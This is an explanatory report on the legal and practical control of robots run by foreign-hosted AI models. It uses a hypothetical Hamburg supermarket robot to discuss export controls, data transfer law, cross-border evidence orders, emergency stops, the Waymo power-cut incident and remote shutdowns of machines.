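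It is also unclear which model could be next. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. The paper lists which models the framework covers as an open question.

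A robot's owner most needs to know who counts as a user. Greenberg Traurig warns that such an order can cover automated requests as well as people who log in, including requests from autonomous agents and tools with a built-in model. A robot in Hamburg that calls a restricted model would fall into the same category. If it had depended on Fable 5, it would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening and waited at least 19 days to get it back.

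The supermarket could switch to another model, but a new model may move the arm differently, so somebody would have to test it before customers came near the robot. A careful buyer will ask in advance which substitute the supplier has tested and whether the robot can do anything useful without a model.

### Controls on what comes in

The country of operation can also use trade rules to refuse a machine entry. This works well for a finished product, because customs officers in Hamburg can hold a robot, open it and send it back to Osaka. But if the robot runs on a model hosted in Virginia, the model never passes through customs, and the US company could replace it with a model from another country a week after the robot is cleared.

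An import ban aimed at the software would therefore have to apply after the robot is sold. It would need to name the suppliers or countries whose models may not direct the robot, cover later updates, and require someone in Europe to report any change. To check compliance, an inspector would use the same map of the control chain that an accident investigator needs. Germany could not easily impose such a ban alone, because the European Union largely controls trade policy.

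Such a ban could make sense if the fear is that a foreign government might order a supplier to misuse thousands of machines at once. It would do little to prevent ordinary accidents, because a model from a friendly country can miscalculate the position of a customer's hand as easily as one from a hostile country.

Governments can also threaten import restrictions in a dispute about something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may consider them against countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule. The United States could then restrict imports from a country because of what happens in its data centres.

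China's export controls can affect robots at an earlier stage, when the maker buys parts. On 9 October 2025 China announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in many electric motors, including those in robot arms. A manufacturer in Osaka could need Chinese permission for the magnets long before it thought about a customer in Germany. According to Squire Patton Boggs, China then agreed to suspend these controls in exchange for the US suspending the half-ownership rule for its company blacklist.

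### Should trade controls govern what robots do?

Trade controls are fast, and they work where the model is. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off two models in one evening without entering a building. The threat of penalties was enough because the company's staff and much of its business were within reach of American courts. German officials cannot enter the data centre in Virginia, and no German regulator has comparable power over a model abroad.

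Licence requirements can also prevent harm by stopping a robot or its software from reaching a weapons factory, whereas product safety rules are usually written for legitimate customers. A licence can carry conditions, such as the January chip rule's requirement that buyers screen their remote users.

An export licence is no evidence that a machine is safe, and a buyer should not accept it as such. None of the four checks covers whether the robot can tell a bottle from a hand. The Hamburg robot injures a customer despite passing all four, and a much safer robot could fail them because of who owns the shop.

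The June order also shows how blunt these controls can be. The government wanted to keep the models from foreign nationals, but American customers lost them too. The withdrawal also weakened allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios. When a model controls a robot, a sudden cut-off creates physical risks as well, because the arm may be holding something heavy when the commands stop.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that the administration was continuing an older feud with Anthropic over military use of its models. This is hard to test while the evidence is secret. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a transparent process set out in law.

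The United States could try to use export licences as safety permits, for example by letting a company direct robots abroad only if it keeps records of every movement and answers questions from foreign inspectors. That would give Germany some of the oversight it lacks. But American officials would decide which robots were safe enough for German shops, and they would have strong reason to put American security first. They could also drop the conditions in a later trade deal, just as the United States suspended its ownership rule and China suspended its rare-earth controls.

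Export controls are a sensible way to keep a robot out of a missile factory but a poor way to protect shoppers, who need rules on force limits, testing and emergency stops that apply regardless of who owns the supermarket. A German inspector who thinks the Virginia model is dangerous can ask the Commerce Department to restrict it, but an injury to a customer in Hamburg doesn't oblige the department to act under any of the four checks.

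## What data may leave the country and who can obtain the logs

The Hamburg robot has to send pictures of the supermarket to Virginia, and sometimes to Manila, in order to work. Privacy law limits what it may send. After the accident, the same pictures become evidence, and German investigators have to obtain them from abroad.

### One day's data

Suppose each of the robot's three cameras sends compressed video at 1 megabit per second for the 12 hours a day the shop is open. At eight bits per byte, 3 megabits per second for 43,200 seconds comes to 16,200 megabytes (MB), or about 16 gigabytes, a day. The other figures below rest on similar assumptions.

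| Data | Destination | Assumption | MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Virginia | Three cameras at 1 megabit per second | 16,200 |
| Video for remote workers | Manila | Workers help for 4% of the day, as in Japan | 650 |
| Sound | Virginia | One microphone at 64 kilobits per second | 350 |
| Record of commands carried out | Virginia | 50 commands a second, 30 bytes each | 65 |
| Map of the aisles | Virginia | One updated map | 50 |
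| Fault reports | Osaka | 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes | Under 1 |

Video makes up about 97% of the data and causes most of the privacy problems. The commands and fault reports, which an investigator will want first, would fill only about 24 gigabytes a year, so the supermarket could easily keep a copy.

### May the data go to Virginia and Manila?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Video of shoppers' faces therefore counts as personal data, even if the model uses it only to find juice bottles, but a motor's temperature normally doesn't. The supermarket needs a legal ground for filming, must tell customers about it, and should send no more data than the robot needs. Leaving out the microphone is advisable, because German criminal law forbids recording private conversations without permission.

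The video may go to Virginia if the US company has joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, whose members promise to protect European data. The EU's General Court upheld the framework in September 2025, and the French politician who challenged it appealed. A company outside the framework can sign the European Commission's standard contractual clauses instead, but the supermarket must then check whether American surveillance law would undermine them.

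The Commission has not recognised Philippine privacy law as adequate, so the US company would normally have to bind its contractors in Manila to similar clauses. This would apply even if the video stayed on a server in Frankfurt, because letting somebody abroad view personal data also counts as a transfer. In 2025 the Irish data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data remotely. TikTok appealed the decision.

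For non-personal data, the main law is the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It does not require such data to stay in Europe. It gives the user of a connected product, here the supermarket, a right to the data the product generates. Makers must design products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 to give users easy access to this data. The right covers raw and lightly processed data, but not conclusions that a company's algorithms derive from it. The US company might therefore have to hand over the angle of every joint, but could withhold data on why the model moved the arm.

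### Chinese and American limits

China's detailed February 2026 guidelines on vehicle data also treat viewing data from abroad as an export, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data* (2026). If a robotaxi company in Shanghai hired helpers in Manila, it would be exporting any data they could see, even if every file stayed on a server in China.

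The company would need a government security assessment to export any "important data", which covers 27 categories and 51 types, according to *China unveils new auto data transfer rules* (Cheng, 2026). It would also need one to export personal information about more than a million people in a calendar year, or sensitive information about more than 10,000. Smaller exports of personal information may need only a standard contract or a certificate, and exports covering fewer than 100,000 people need neither if they contain nothing sensitive. An emergency exemption lets a company send personal information abroad to protect somebody's life or health, but it doesn't cover important data.

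The US Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) restricts access, on national security grounds, to data linked to the US government and large collections of sensitive data about Americans. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and applies to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela (National Law Review, *The DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Rule*, 2025). American companies may not sell such data to those countries and may share it with employees, vendors and investors there only under strict cybersecurity conditions (DLA Piper, *DOJ Data Security Program compliance*, 2025).

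The rule applies to biometric identifiers, which can include facial images, when the data covers more than 1,000 people. An American supermarket chain whose robots filmed that many shoppers might therefore have to meet the rule's conditions before hiring helpers in Shenzhen. The rule would not restrict hiring helpers in Manila. It also does not protect shoppers in Hamburg, because it covers only Americans' data.

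### When the model or the workers have to move

A data localisation rule requires certain data to be stored or processed inside a country. How it affects a robot depends on exactly what it forbids.

| Rule | Can the model stay abroad? | Can remote workers stay abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy in the country | Yes | Yes |
| Export only with permission | Yes, once the authorities agree | Yes, once the authorities agree |
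| No export, and no viewing from abroad | No | No |

A model in Virginia needs the robot's video to direct its movements, so under a complete ban on exporting that video, both the model and the remote workers would have to be in the country where the robot operates. The company could avoid moving them only by changing what the robot sends. For example, software on the robot could blur faces before the video leaves the shop. This might satisfy a rule about personal data, but not one that protects maps of the building.

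The right rule depends on what a government is worried about. If it fears that a foreign state will read the data, keeping a local copy does not help, because the original has still gone abroad. If it wants its inspectors to have the data they need to investigate accidents, as Germany does with the Hamburg robot, a local copy is enough, and moving the data centre would add a large cost for little benefit.

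### The Unitree robot that reported to China

A buyer cannot rely on the maker to disclose all the data a robot sends. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reported that the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, was sending data to Chinese servers without notifying its owner.

The researchers took apart the robot's software and monitored its network traffic. On 9 September 2025 they also recorded ten minutes of outgoing data at the point where the software encrypts it. The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds, containing its battery state, its orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running services. It connected to the servers within five seconds of starting up and reconnected by itself if the link broke.

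Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1 a "covert surveillance node", which goes further than their evidence. They found that its cameras and microphones fed channels inside the robot and that it had software for streaming video to the cloud. But they wrote that they could not confirm from their limited inspection that sound or video went to the servers.

Their measurements also leave most of the traffic unexplained. They measured 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second on the two server connections. At a steady rate, that would be about 15 gigabytes a day, but the five-minute reports add up to only 1.3 megabytes. The rest could be short bursts, software updates or something more worrying, and a ten-minute recording cannot show which. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from a Czech research institute, cautions that the public evidence rests mainly on two studies and nobody has replicated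 it at scale across all versions of the robot's software.

The researchers argue that the transfers break the GDPR because owners receive no notice and give no consent. This argument is strong if the robot sends video of people, but weaker if it sends joint temperatures, which identify nobody unless somebody combines them with other records.

Unitree replied on 29 September 2025 in a LinkedIn statement, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The company acknowledged "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and said it had completed most of the fixes. The quoted passage does not explain what the robots send to China or why. Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May about a separate Bluetooth flaw that lets a nearby attacker take full control of a robot, and the company had stopped answering them in July.

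According to ZHAW's *How secure are robots?*, a Swiss university keeps its G1 off the internet, so the robot cannot send anything. The Hamburg supermarket can't do this because its robot needs the AI hosted in Virginia. The supermarket can still follow CIIRC's advice to record all traffic when the robot first starts and then block every destination it has not approved. It should also keep copies of the logs off the robot, since an attacker with full control of it could alter the originals.

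### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

Most recordings of the accident are in Virginia, so German investigators need a way to make a company hand over data it holds abroad. American investigators faced a similar problem in 2013, when a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drugs case. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails from its data centre in Dublin.

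Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland and that the government should ask the Irish authorities for help. The government answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress changed the law the next month and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

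The CLOUD Act requires providers of communications and remote computing services under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. If the US company counts as such a provider, American investigators could obtain the robot's logs even from a server in Frankfurt. A provider can ask a court to cancel an order for data if the customer is not American and lives abroad, and if complying could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.

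Britain and Australia have such agreements, which also let their investigators send orders directly to American providers in serious criminal cases. Germany has none. The EU and the United States were still negotiating one in June 2026 (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*).

Without an agreement, an older American law generally forbids these providers to give the contents of a customer's communications to a foreign government unless the customer consents. If the US company cites this law to refuse a request from a prosecutor in Hamburg, the supermarket may be able to make disclosure lawful by consenting in writing to the release of its own robot's data.

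### What a German prosecutor can order

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. Like the CLOUD Act, it covers data "regardless of the location", according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*. An authority in one member state can send an order directly to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another.

| What the order covers | Example | Who can issue it | For which offences |
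|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber and identification data | Who held an account | A judge or prosecutor | Any |
| Traffic data | When the robot contacted Virginia | A judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, or a listed offence |
| Content | Video from the aisle | A judge | Maximum sentence of at least three years, or a listed offence |
| Preservation of any of these | A freeze on all records of the accident | A judge or prosecutor | Any |

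Police and other criminal investigators can also issue orders if the right judge or prosecutor approves them. Negligently injuring somebody carries a maximum sentence of three years in Germany, so the Hamburg case only just qualifies for an order to produce the video.

The US company's representative, say in Dublin, would have ten days to produce the data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. An accident that has already happened would not normally meet that test, but it might if the same faulty model were still controlling robots in other shops. A preservation order takes effect without delay and lasts 60 days, and the authority can extend it by 30 days.

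For some traffic data and content, the German authority must also notify its Irish counterpart, which has ten days to refuse. The German authority can skip this notice if it reasonably believes that the offence took place in Germany and that the person whose data it wants lives there. A request for the supermarket's video would probably meet both conditions, but a request for the Manila worker's activity records would not. Ireland would have to be notified of that second request and could refuse it if the careless act was not a crime under Irish law.

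The company can object that the order contains obvious errors, lacks necessary information or covers data the company doesn't have. It can also object that complying would break another country's law, in which case a court weighs the two countries' interests and their links to the case. Salgado and colleagues point out that the company usually sees only a certificate summarising the order, so it may not be able to spot flaws in the order's reasoning. A company that ignores a valid order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

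### Gaps in the e-Evidence rules

The US company may not count as a covered provider. The regulation covers communications services, internet-address services, services that let users communicate with one another, and services that store or process data for users and have storage as "a defining component". A company that sells an archive of robot recordings fits the definition, but one that only receives pictures and sends back movement commands could argue that storage is incidental to its service.

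The firm that rents out the server space is probably covered by the rules on obtaining data, but prosecutors must normally seek the data from the company that decides how it is used. They can go to the firm storing the data only if they cannot identify that company or if approaching it might harm the investigation.

The US company may also have no representative in the EU to receive the order. Existing providers had until 18 August 2026 to name one, according to Baker McKenzie's *European criminal law enforcement is stepping up* (2026), but new entrants get six months. If the company first entered the European market in January 2027, it could still lawfully have no representative when the robot injures the customer in March.

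National laws were late too. Member states had until 18 February 2026 to pass them, according to Salgado and colleagues, but the German Federal Government's *Transmitting digital evidence more quickly* (2026) reports that Germany's took effect only on 18 August. Two days later, only three member states, including Germany, were implementing the rules, according to Noerr's *The E-Evidence Act* (2026). If no representative exists, the prosecutor may have to ask the American authorities for legal assistance, which is usually much slower.

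These orders are available only in criminal proceedings, so a safety inspector cannot use them to find out why the arm moved, nor can the customer use them to support a claim for €200,000. But a suspect can ask for one, so a supermarket manager accused of negligence could try to obtain recordings showing that the model was at fault.

The injured customer can use the GDPR to ask the supermarket for a copy of their personal data, including video of the accident. The supermarket normally has a month to answer. The customer may need a court's disclosure order to get records that aren't about them, such as the model's test results.

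### What to preserve after an accident

An e-Evidence order covers only data that exists when the order arrives. Shop video may already be deleted by then, because European data protection authorities expect a good reason for keeping it for more than about 72 hours. A future legal claim is a good reason, but somebody has to stop the automatic deletion in time.

Once the injured person is safe, the supermarket should disconnect the robot from the network, so that no update can overwrite its memory, and leave its computer running until a specialist has copied it. The same day, it should write to the companies in Osaka, Virginia and Manila and ask them to freeze these records:

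- the camera images and sensor readings, with the time of each
- the instructions the model received and the movements it returned
- the commands that reached the motors, where each came from, and any that the safety layer changed or blocked
- what the Manila worker saw and did, and whether they were driving or assisting
- network delays and failures
- the exact version of the model and all other software

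It is easy to forget to preserve the version of the model that moved the arm. If the company retrains its model every few weeks, it may replace that version before a judge signs an order. Investigators could then no longer check whether the old version makes the same mistake when given the same pictures. The company can keep the old version in Virginia without handing it over if it agrees to run this test.

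Whoever copies a file should also calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. The US company could routinely send the supermarket a hash of each day's logs. If the company later produced an altered log, its hash would not match the one the supermarket had received.

### What the contract should require

A contract can give the supermarket most of this without a judge, but only if somebody negotiates it before the sale. China's vehicle guidelines are a useful model for storage. They require companies to keep all cross-border traffic for a week, samples for at least a month, and activity logs for at least three years. The Hamburg contract could likewise set a short retention period for the bulky video and a much longer one for the small logs. Three years would be slightly too short for the logs, because an injured person in Germany generally has three years from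 the end of the year of the accident to sue. Four years of command and fault logs would take up less than 100 gigabytes.

The contract should also require the US company to:

1. keep a daily copy of the command and fault logs in Germany, in a format that an outside expert can read
2. stop deletion automatically whenever the robot detects a collision or somebody presses the emergency stop
3. hand over the video and the worker's records within 48 hours of an accident
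4. accept the supermarket's advance consent to release its data to German authorities
5. name a representative in the EU before the robot starts work, even if the law allows more time
6. impose the same duties on the Manila contractor, and keep them in force after the contract ends

The US company may object to the third term because the recordings could reveal trade secrets. An independent expert could hold the sensitive parts. The company also has less reason to resist because, if a worker in Manila pushed the joystick the wrong way or the Osaka company's force limiter failed, the logs are its best evidence that its model was not to blame.

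## Stopping the machine from the country where it acts

A customer whose hand is trapped against a shelf must be able to stop the robot within seconds, without help from anyone in Virginia or Manila. Officials can take one machine or a whole fleet out of service, but more slowly.

### Seven ways to stop a robot

The times below are rough estimates, and the order runs from fastest to slowest.

| Method | Who can use it | Time | How it can fail |
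|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency button | Anyone within reach | Under a second after the press | Nobody can reach it, or the arm freezes on top of a hand |
| Onboard fallback | The machine's own software | Under a second for an arm, up to minutes for a car | The software misses the problem or stops in a bad place |
| Main switch | Shop staff | Under a minute | Staff can't find it, or the arm drops its load |
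| Cutting the network | Shop staff | Seconds to minutes | The robot has another connection or a model on board |
| Seizure | Police and prosecutors | Minutes to hours | Identical robots elsewhere keep running |
| Suspending a permit | The authority that issued it | Days to months | The machine never needed a permit |
| Product recall | The maker, or an authority that orders one | Weeks to months | Owners ignore it, or the repair doesn't work |

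A customer may press the emergency stop button even though the robot belongs to the supermarket. German civil law even lets people damage somebody else's property to avert an imminent danger from it, if the damage is not out of proportion. The EU's machinery rules require the emergency stop to work in every operating mode, including remote control by joystick. Under those rules, releasing the button must not by itself restart the robot.

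Cutting the network will not always stop a robot. Unplugging the shop's router stops the Hamburg robot, but it would not stop one that could switch to a mobile connection or keep operating with a model on its own computer.

The first four methods need no signal from abroad. Avoiding delay is only a small benefit, since the arm moves just a few centimetres while a signal travels from Manila. The bigger danger is that the problem requiring a stop may also break the connection or overwhelm the people at the other end. A power cut in Hamburg could put the lights out, disrupt the robot's cameras and shut down the router at the same time.

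### When stopping at once is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is the safe state a machine is meant to reach when it cannot continue. For vehicles, the Law Commission describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. The main difficulty is choosing where to stop.

A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is stable, but the next lorry may hit it. According to Interiano, Aurora requires its driverless trucks to stay safe if no remote assistant answers a request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Pulling off works only if the truck can still steer and has somewhere to go. Designers therefore need to rank the fallbacks, with stopping in the lane last.

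A small four-rotor drone falls if its motors stop, and an aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land, so their fallback is usually to return or to land at a place chosen before take-off. During surgery, freezing the robot's arms is safer than letting them move uncontrolled, but an instrument may be holding a blood vessel shut, so the standby surgeon must take control quickly.

A shop robot is easier to stop safely, since it can usually stop where it is. But cutting power to the motors immediately may let a heavy crate swing or fall. Braking before cutting the power takes slightly longer but keeps hold of the crate. If the robot's arm has stopped against a person, staff also need a way to move it by hand.

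### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's first public explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions for a response, blocking traffic.

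Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. that day. The most widely repeated figure, about 1,500 stalled Waymo vehicles, is therefore wrong. Senator Dave Cortese's office gave that figure in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. Waymo added that some of these were ordinary stops in traffic, and that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

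The senator's office also said that responders trying to reach companies faced delays of up to 53 minutes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) traces this figure to a single call, in which an emergency staff member spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline in all, averaging about five minutes each.

Together, the two filings show how the afternoon went:

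| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals fail |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Requests to Waymo's remote workers rise far above normal |
| 17:28 | The city asks Waymo to move a car that has stopped an ambulance |
| 17:32 | The city tells self-driving companies to avoid the area around another fire |
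| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew on its way there |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service, and the city asks again about the car in the ambulance's way |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Suspending the service stopped new rides but left stalled cars on the streets, and most of the problems the city recorded came afterwards. SFMTA acknowledges that its records do not allow it to fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. But it identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

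Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution when a single car can't determine how to proceed at a junction. It fails when hundreds of cars need help at once, because the remote workers can't answer them all. The cars needed a fallback, such as pulling over if no answer came within a set time.

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark junctions "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a company director told Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This should prevent the same backlog, but the message might not reach the cars if an earthquake took out the mobile network along with the power. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the same city hearing to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars each remote worker covered, so outsiders cannot judge how well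 the company would cope.

There have been other such cases besides the power cut. In August 2025 a driverless car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to Cortese's office. FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* reports that in July 2026 the federal vehicle safety regulator wrote to developers about cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters or driven into emergency scenes.

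### California's answer

California's rules already give responders some control over driverless cars. A company must answer its emergency hotline within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the responders direct or let them move it. If an official orders cars out of an area, the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes.

From July 2028, SB 1246, the law that will also keep remote drivers inside the United States, will require a company to send a local technician immediately when a car is blocking the road after a crash or breakdown, or when responders ask for one. The technician must have the authority and the means to move the car or tow it away. If a shared fault disables many cars at once, the company must tell the local authorities where the cars are.

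Some vehicles, such as those made by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have no steering wheel for a firefighter to use. If a commercial vehicle lacks manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it into neutral, move it or switch it off for the responders. This could fail as the hotline did in San Francisco, because it needs a connection and an available worker. The law therefore requires the company to send a technician or a tow truck if the remote method doesn't work.

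City and county lawyers can sue a company for up to $5,000 each time it fails to send a technician or report a fleet-wide fault. The fine is up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician, though a court may consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

In San Francisco, the city first asked Waymo at 17:28 to move the car blocking the ambulance. Even if that call had counted as a request for a technician and started that clock, the larger fine would not have applied until 17:58, and by then the patient would already have waited more than half an hour.

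The fines are also small for a company of Waymo's size. SFMTA's records identify three incidents in which Waymo's cars got in the way of fire crews or an ambulance, so the larger fines could have totaled at most $30,000 if each incident involved one car. The technicians are likely to do more good than the fines if the company employs enough of them.

An earlier draft would have required companies to clear an obstruction within five minutes if the car could still drive, and within 30 if it needed a technician or a tow. The California Assembly's transportation committee objected that traffic is too unpredictable for a fixed limit. The final version instead requires the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to publish guidelines on reasonable response times.

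### Seizing a car whose driver is abroad

Police can take a vehicle off the road even when they cannot arrest its driver. The Law Commission relied on this when it proposed banning remote driving from abroad. It suggested giving police the power to stop and seize any vehicle they reasonably believe someone is driving from outside the territory. British police have similar powers over cars driven without a licence or insurance. If the driver of such a car fails to stop, they may enter premises other than a private home to seize it.

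But an officer at the roadside cannot see where a remote driver is sitting. The power would work much better if police could check the number plate against a register of licensed control centres. The car must also respond to a signal to pull over, and whether it does depends on its software or on a driver thousands of kilometres away.

The Hamburg robot is easier to seize because it moves slowly and is in a known supermarket. German police can seize an object to avert an immediate danger, and criminal investigators can seize it as evidence. Officers should press the emergency button first but keep the computer running to preserve evidence. Seizing the robot protects only that supermarket's customers.

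### How California took Waymo off the freeways

A regulator that issues permits can stop a whole fleet. Until April 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a self-driving company's permit. New rules let it instead limit how many cars a company runs, when they run and on what types of road. The DMV used this power against Waymo in November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

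- **18 May:** Incidents occurred that the DMV later called similar to those in November.
- **5 November:** Three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone.
- **6 November:** A Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco highway.
- **11 November:** The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended its freeway rides the same day.

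The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. The company said the construction zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

The regulator acted six days after the first November incident, but almost six months after the ones in May. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Recalls of self-driving software are usually updates sent over the network while the cars stay in service, so a recall can be quick and still leave a dangerous machine in use if the update doesn't fix the fault.

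California's order has no force outside the state, but Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* that the company wanted to evaluate the cars' performance. A local regulator can have this influence when a company uses the same software everywhere and cares about its reputation, but the regulator can't rely on it.

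Hamburg's officials could not do what the DMV did, because the shelf-stocking robot has no permit to suspend. They would have to use product safety law, which lets the market surveillance authority restrict a dangerous machine's sale or order a recall. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond first, but it can act sooner in urgent cases. Until it acts, the supermarket's customers depend on the police and the supermarket for protection.

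### A stop test for the Hamburg robot

The supermarket can test in one morning whether its fast methods work. It should do this before the robot works near customers, in a closed aisle, with a foam hand in place of a real one. An inspector can repeat the test later.

| Action | What should happen | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Press the emergency button | The arm stops, keeps hold of its load and stays still | 0.2 seconds |
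| Cut the link | The arm comes to a controlled stop | 1 second |
| Restore the link | Nothing moves until someone in the shop releases the robot | No movement for 10 minutes |
| Call the operator | A person answers and blocks all remote commands to the robot | 30 seconds to answer, 2 minutes to block |
| Ask for a technician | Someone arrives who can free the arm and remove the robot | 30 minutes |

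The buyer should write down the limits before the test, to avoid the temptation to accept whatever result the robot gives. The first two limits are based on the arm's speed. At 25 centimetres a second, it moves at most 5 centimetres in 0.2 seconds and 25 centimetres in one second. The limit for a cut link can be looser because the button and the force limiter still work without the link. The last two rows use California's figures for driverless cars, which are a reasonable starting point for a shop.

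A phone that films at 60 frames a second can time the arm to within about 0.02 seconds. The tester should repeat the first two actions with the arm fully extended and holding the heaviest crate, and again while a Manila worker is using the joystick. The tester should compare the slowest result with the limit, because an average can hide a stop slow enough to break somebody's finger. A robot that fails about one time in ten could still stop successfully 30 times in a row, so the test can expose a bad robot but cannot prove that a robot is safe. The supermarket should repeat the test after every software update that affects movement.

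If the button fails, the robot should not run near customers. A slow answer on the phone is less serious, as long as a trained employee is in the shop.

San Francisco exposed a weakness in the phone test, which doesn't show how the company would respond in a large failure. Waymo's remote workers usually respond promptly, so a single call on a quiet day would probably have gone well. A better test would require the US company to disconnect robots in many shops at once and let them all call for help. Koopman, an expert quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), recommended that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. A single supermarket can't organise such a drill, but it can ask for the results of the last one. If there has never been one, the supermarket should plan for its calls to go unanswered.

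## Stopping the machine from the country that controls it

The US company can stop the Hamburg robot without sending anyone to Germany, because the robot stops when the company's server in Virginia stops responding. A company with this power can halt a dangerous machine that nobody nearby can stop, but it can also halt one that people nearby depend on.

### Four methods and who may use them

| Method | Who can use it | Effect | What keeps working |
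|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an account | AI provider or cloud host | The server refuses one customer's requests | Software on the machine |
| Withdraw a model | AI provider | Every machine that uses the model loses it | Machines with another model |
| Send an update or lock command | Manufacturer, or a dealer with access | The machine's own software refuses to run | Machines that are offline |
| Block a location or device | Satellite or mobile network operator | The machine loses its connection | Machines with a second connection |

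A provider that can send a stop command doesn't necessarily have the legal right to do so. It usually relies on its contract for that right, which may let it suspend a customer for misuse or unpaid bills. Sanctions forbid dealings with certain people and leave each company to work out which customers they cover. A government can also send an order to one company, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

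Germany can order the machine to be stopped, but it can enforce that order quickly only against the supermarket. The US company might comply to keep its European customers, but it could also refuse.

German law can also forbid some remote shutdowns. In October 2022 the Federal Court of Justice struck down a standard contract clause that let a company remotely block a rented car battery from charging after it ended the rental. The court objected that the driver would lose the use of the car and have to sue to get it back. That case concerned consumers, so a supermarket could not be sure of the same protection.

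Forbidding a stop is harder when American law requires it. A 1996 EU regulation bars European companies from obeying certain American sanctions, but it covers only listed laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, and doesn't bind a company incorporated in Virginia.

### Tractors, inverters and buses

In spring 2022 Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the thieves shipped the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya and then could not use them. The trade publication Farm Equipment reports that the dealer, not John Deere, locked them. Agrotek was protecting its own stolen stock, so it hardly needed anyone's permission, and Russia had no practical way to forbid the lock command.

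The story comes from one Ukrainian businessman. Fylyppov and Lister report that the dealer's lock left the thieves unable to use any of the machines, while Reichenberger (2022) writes in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* that it affected only some.

Solar inverters turn the current from solar panels into the kind that homes use. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* concludes that Deye shut them down over the internet because they had not come through Sol-Ark or its resellers, and that only inverters without an internet connection kept working. According to heise online's *Deactivated Deye and Sol-Ark inverters in the USA*, Deye told owners to contact the company or their vendor about regulatory approval.

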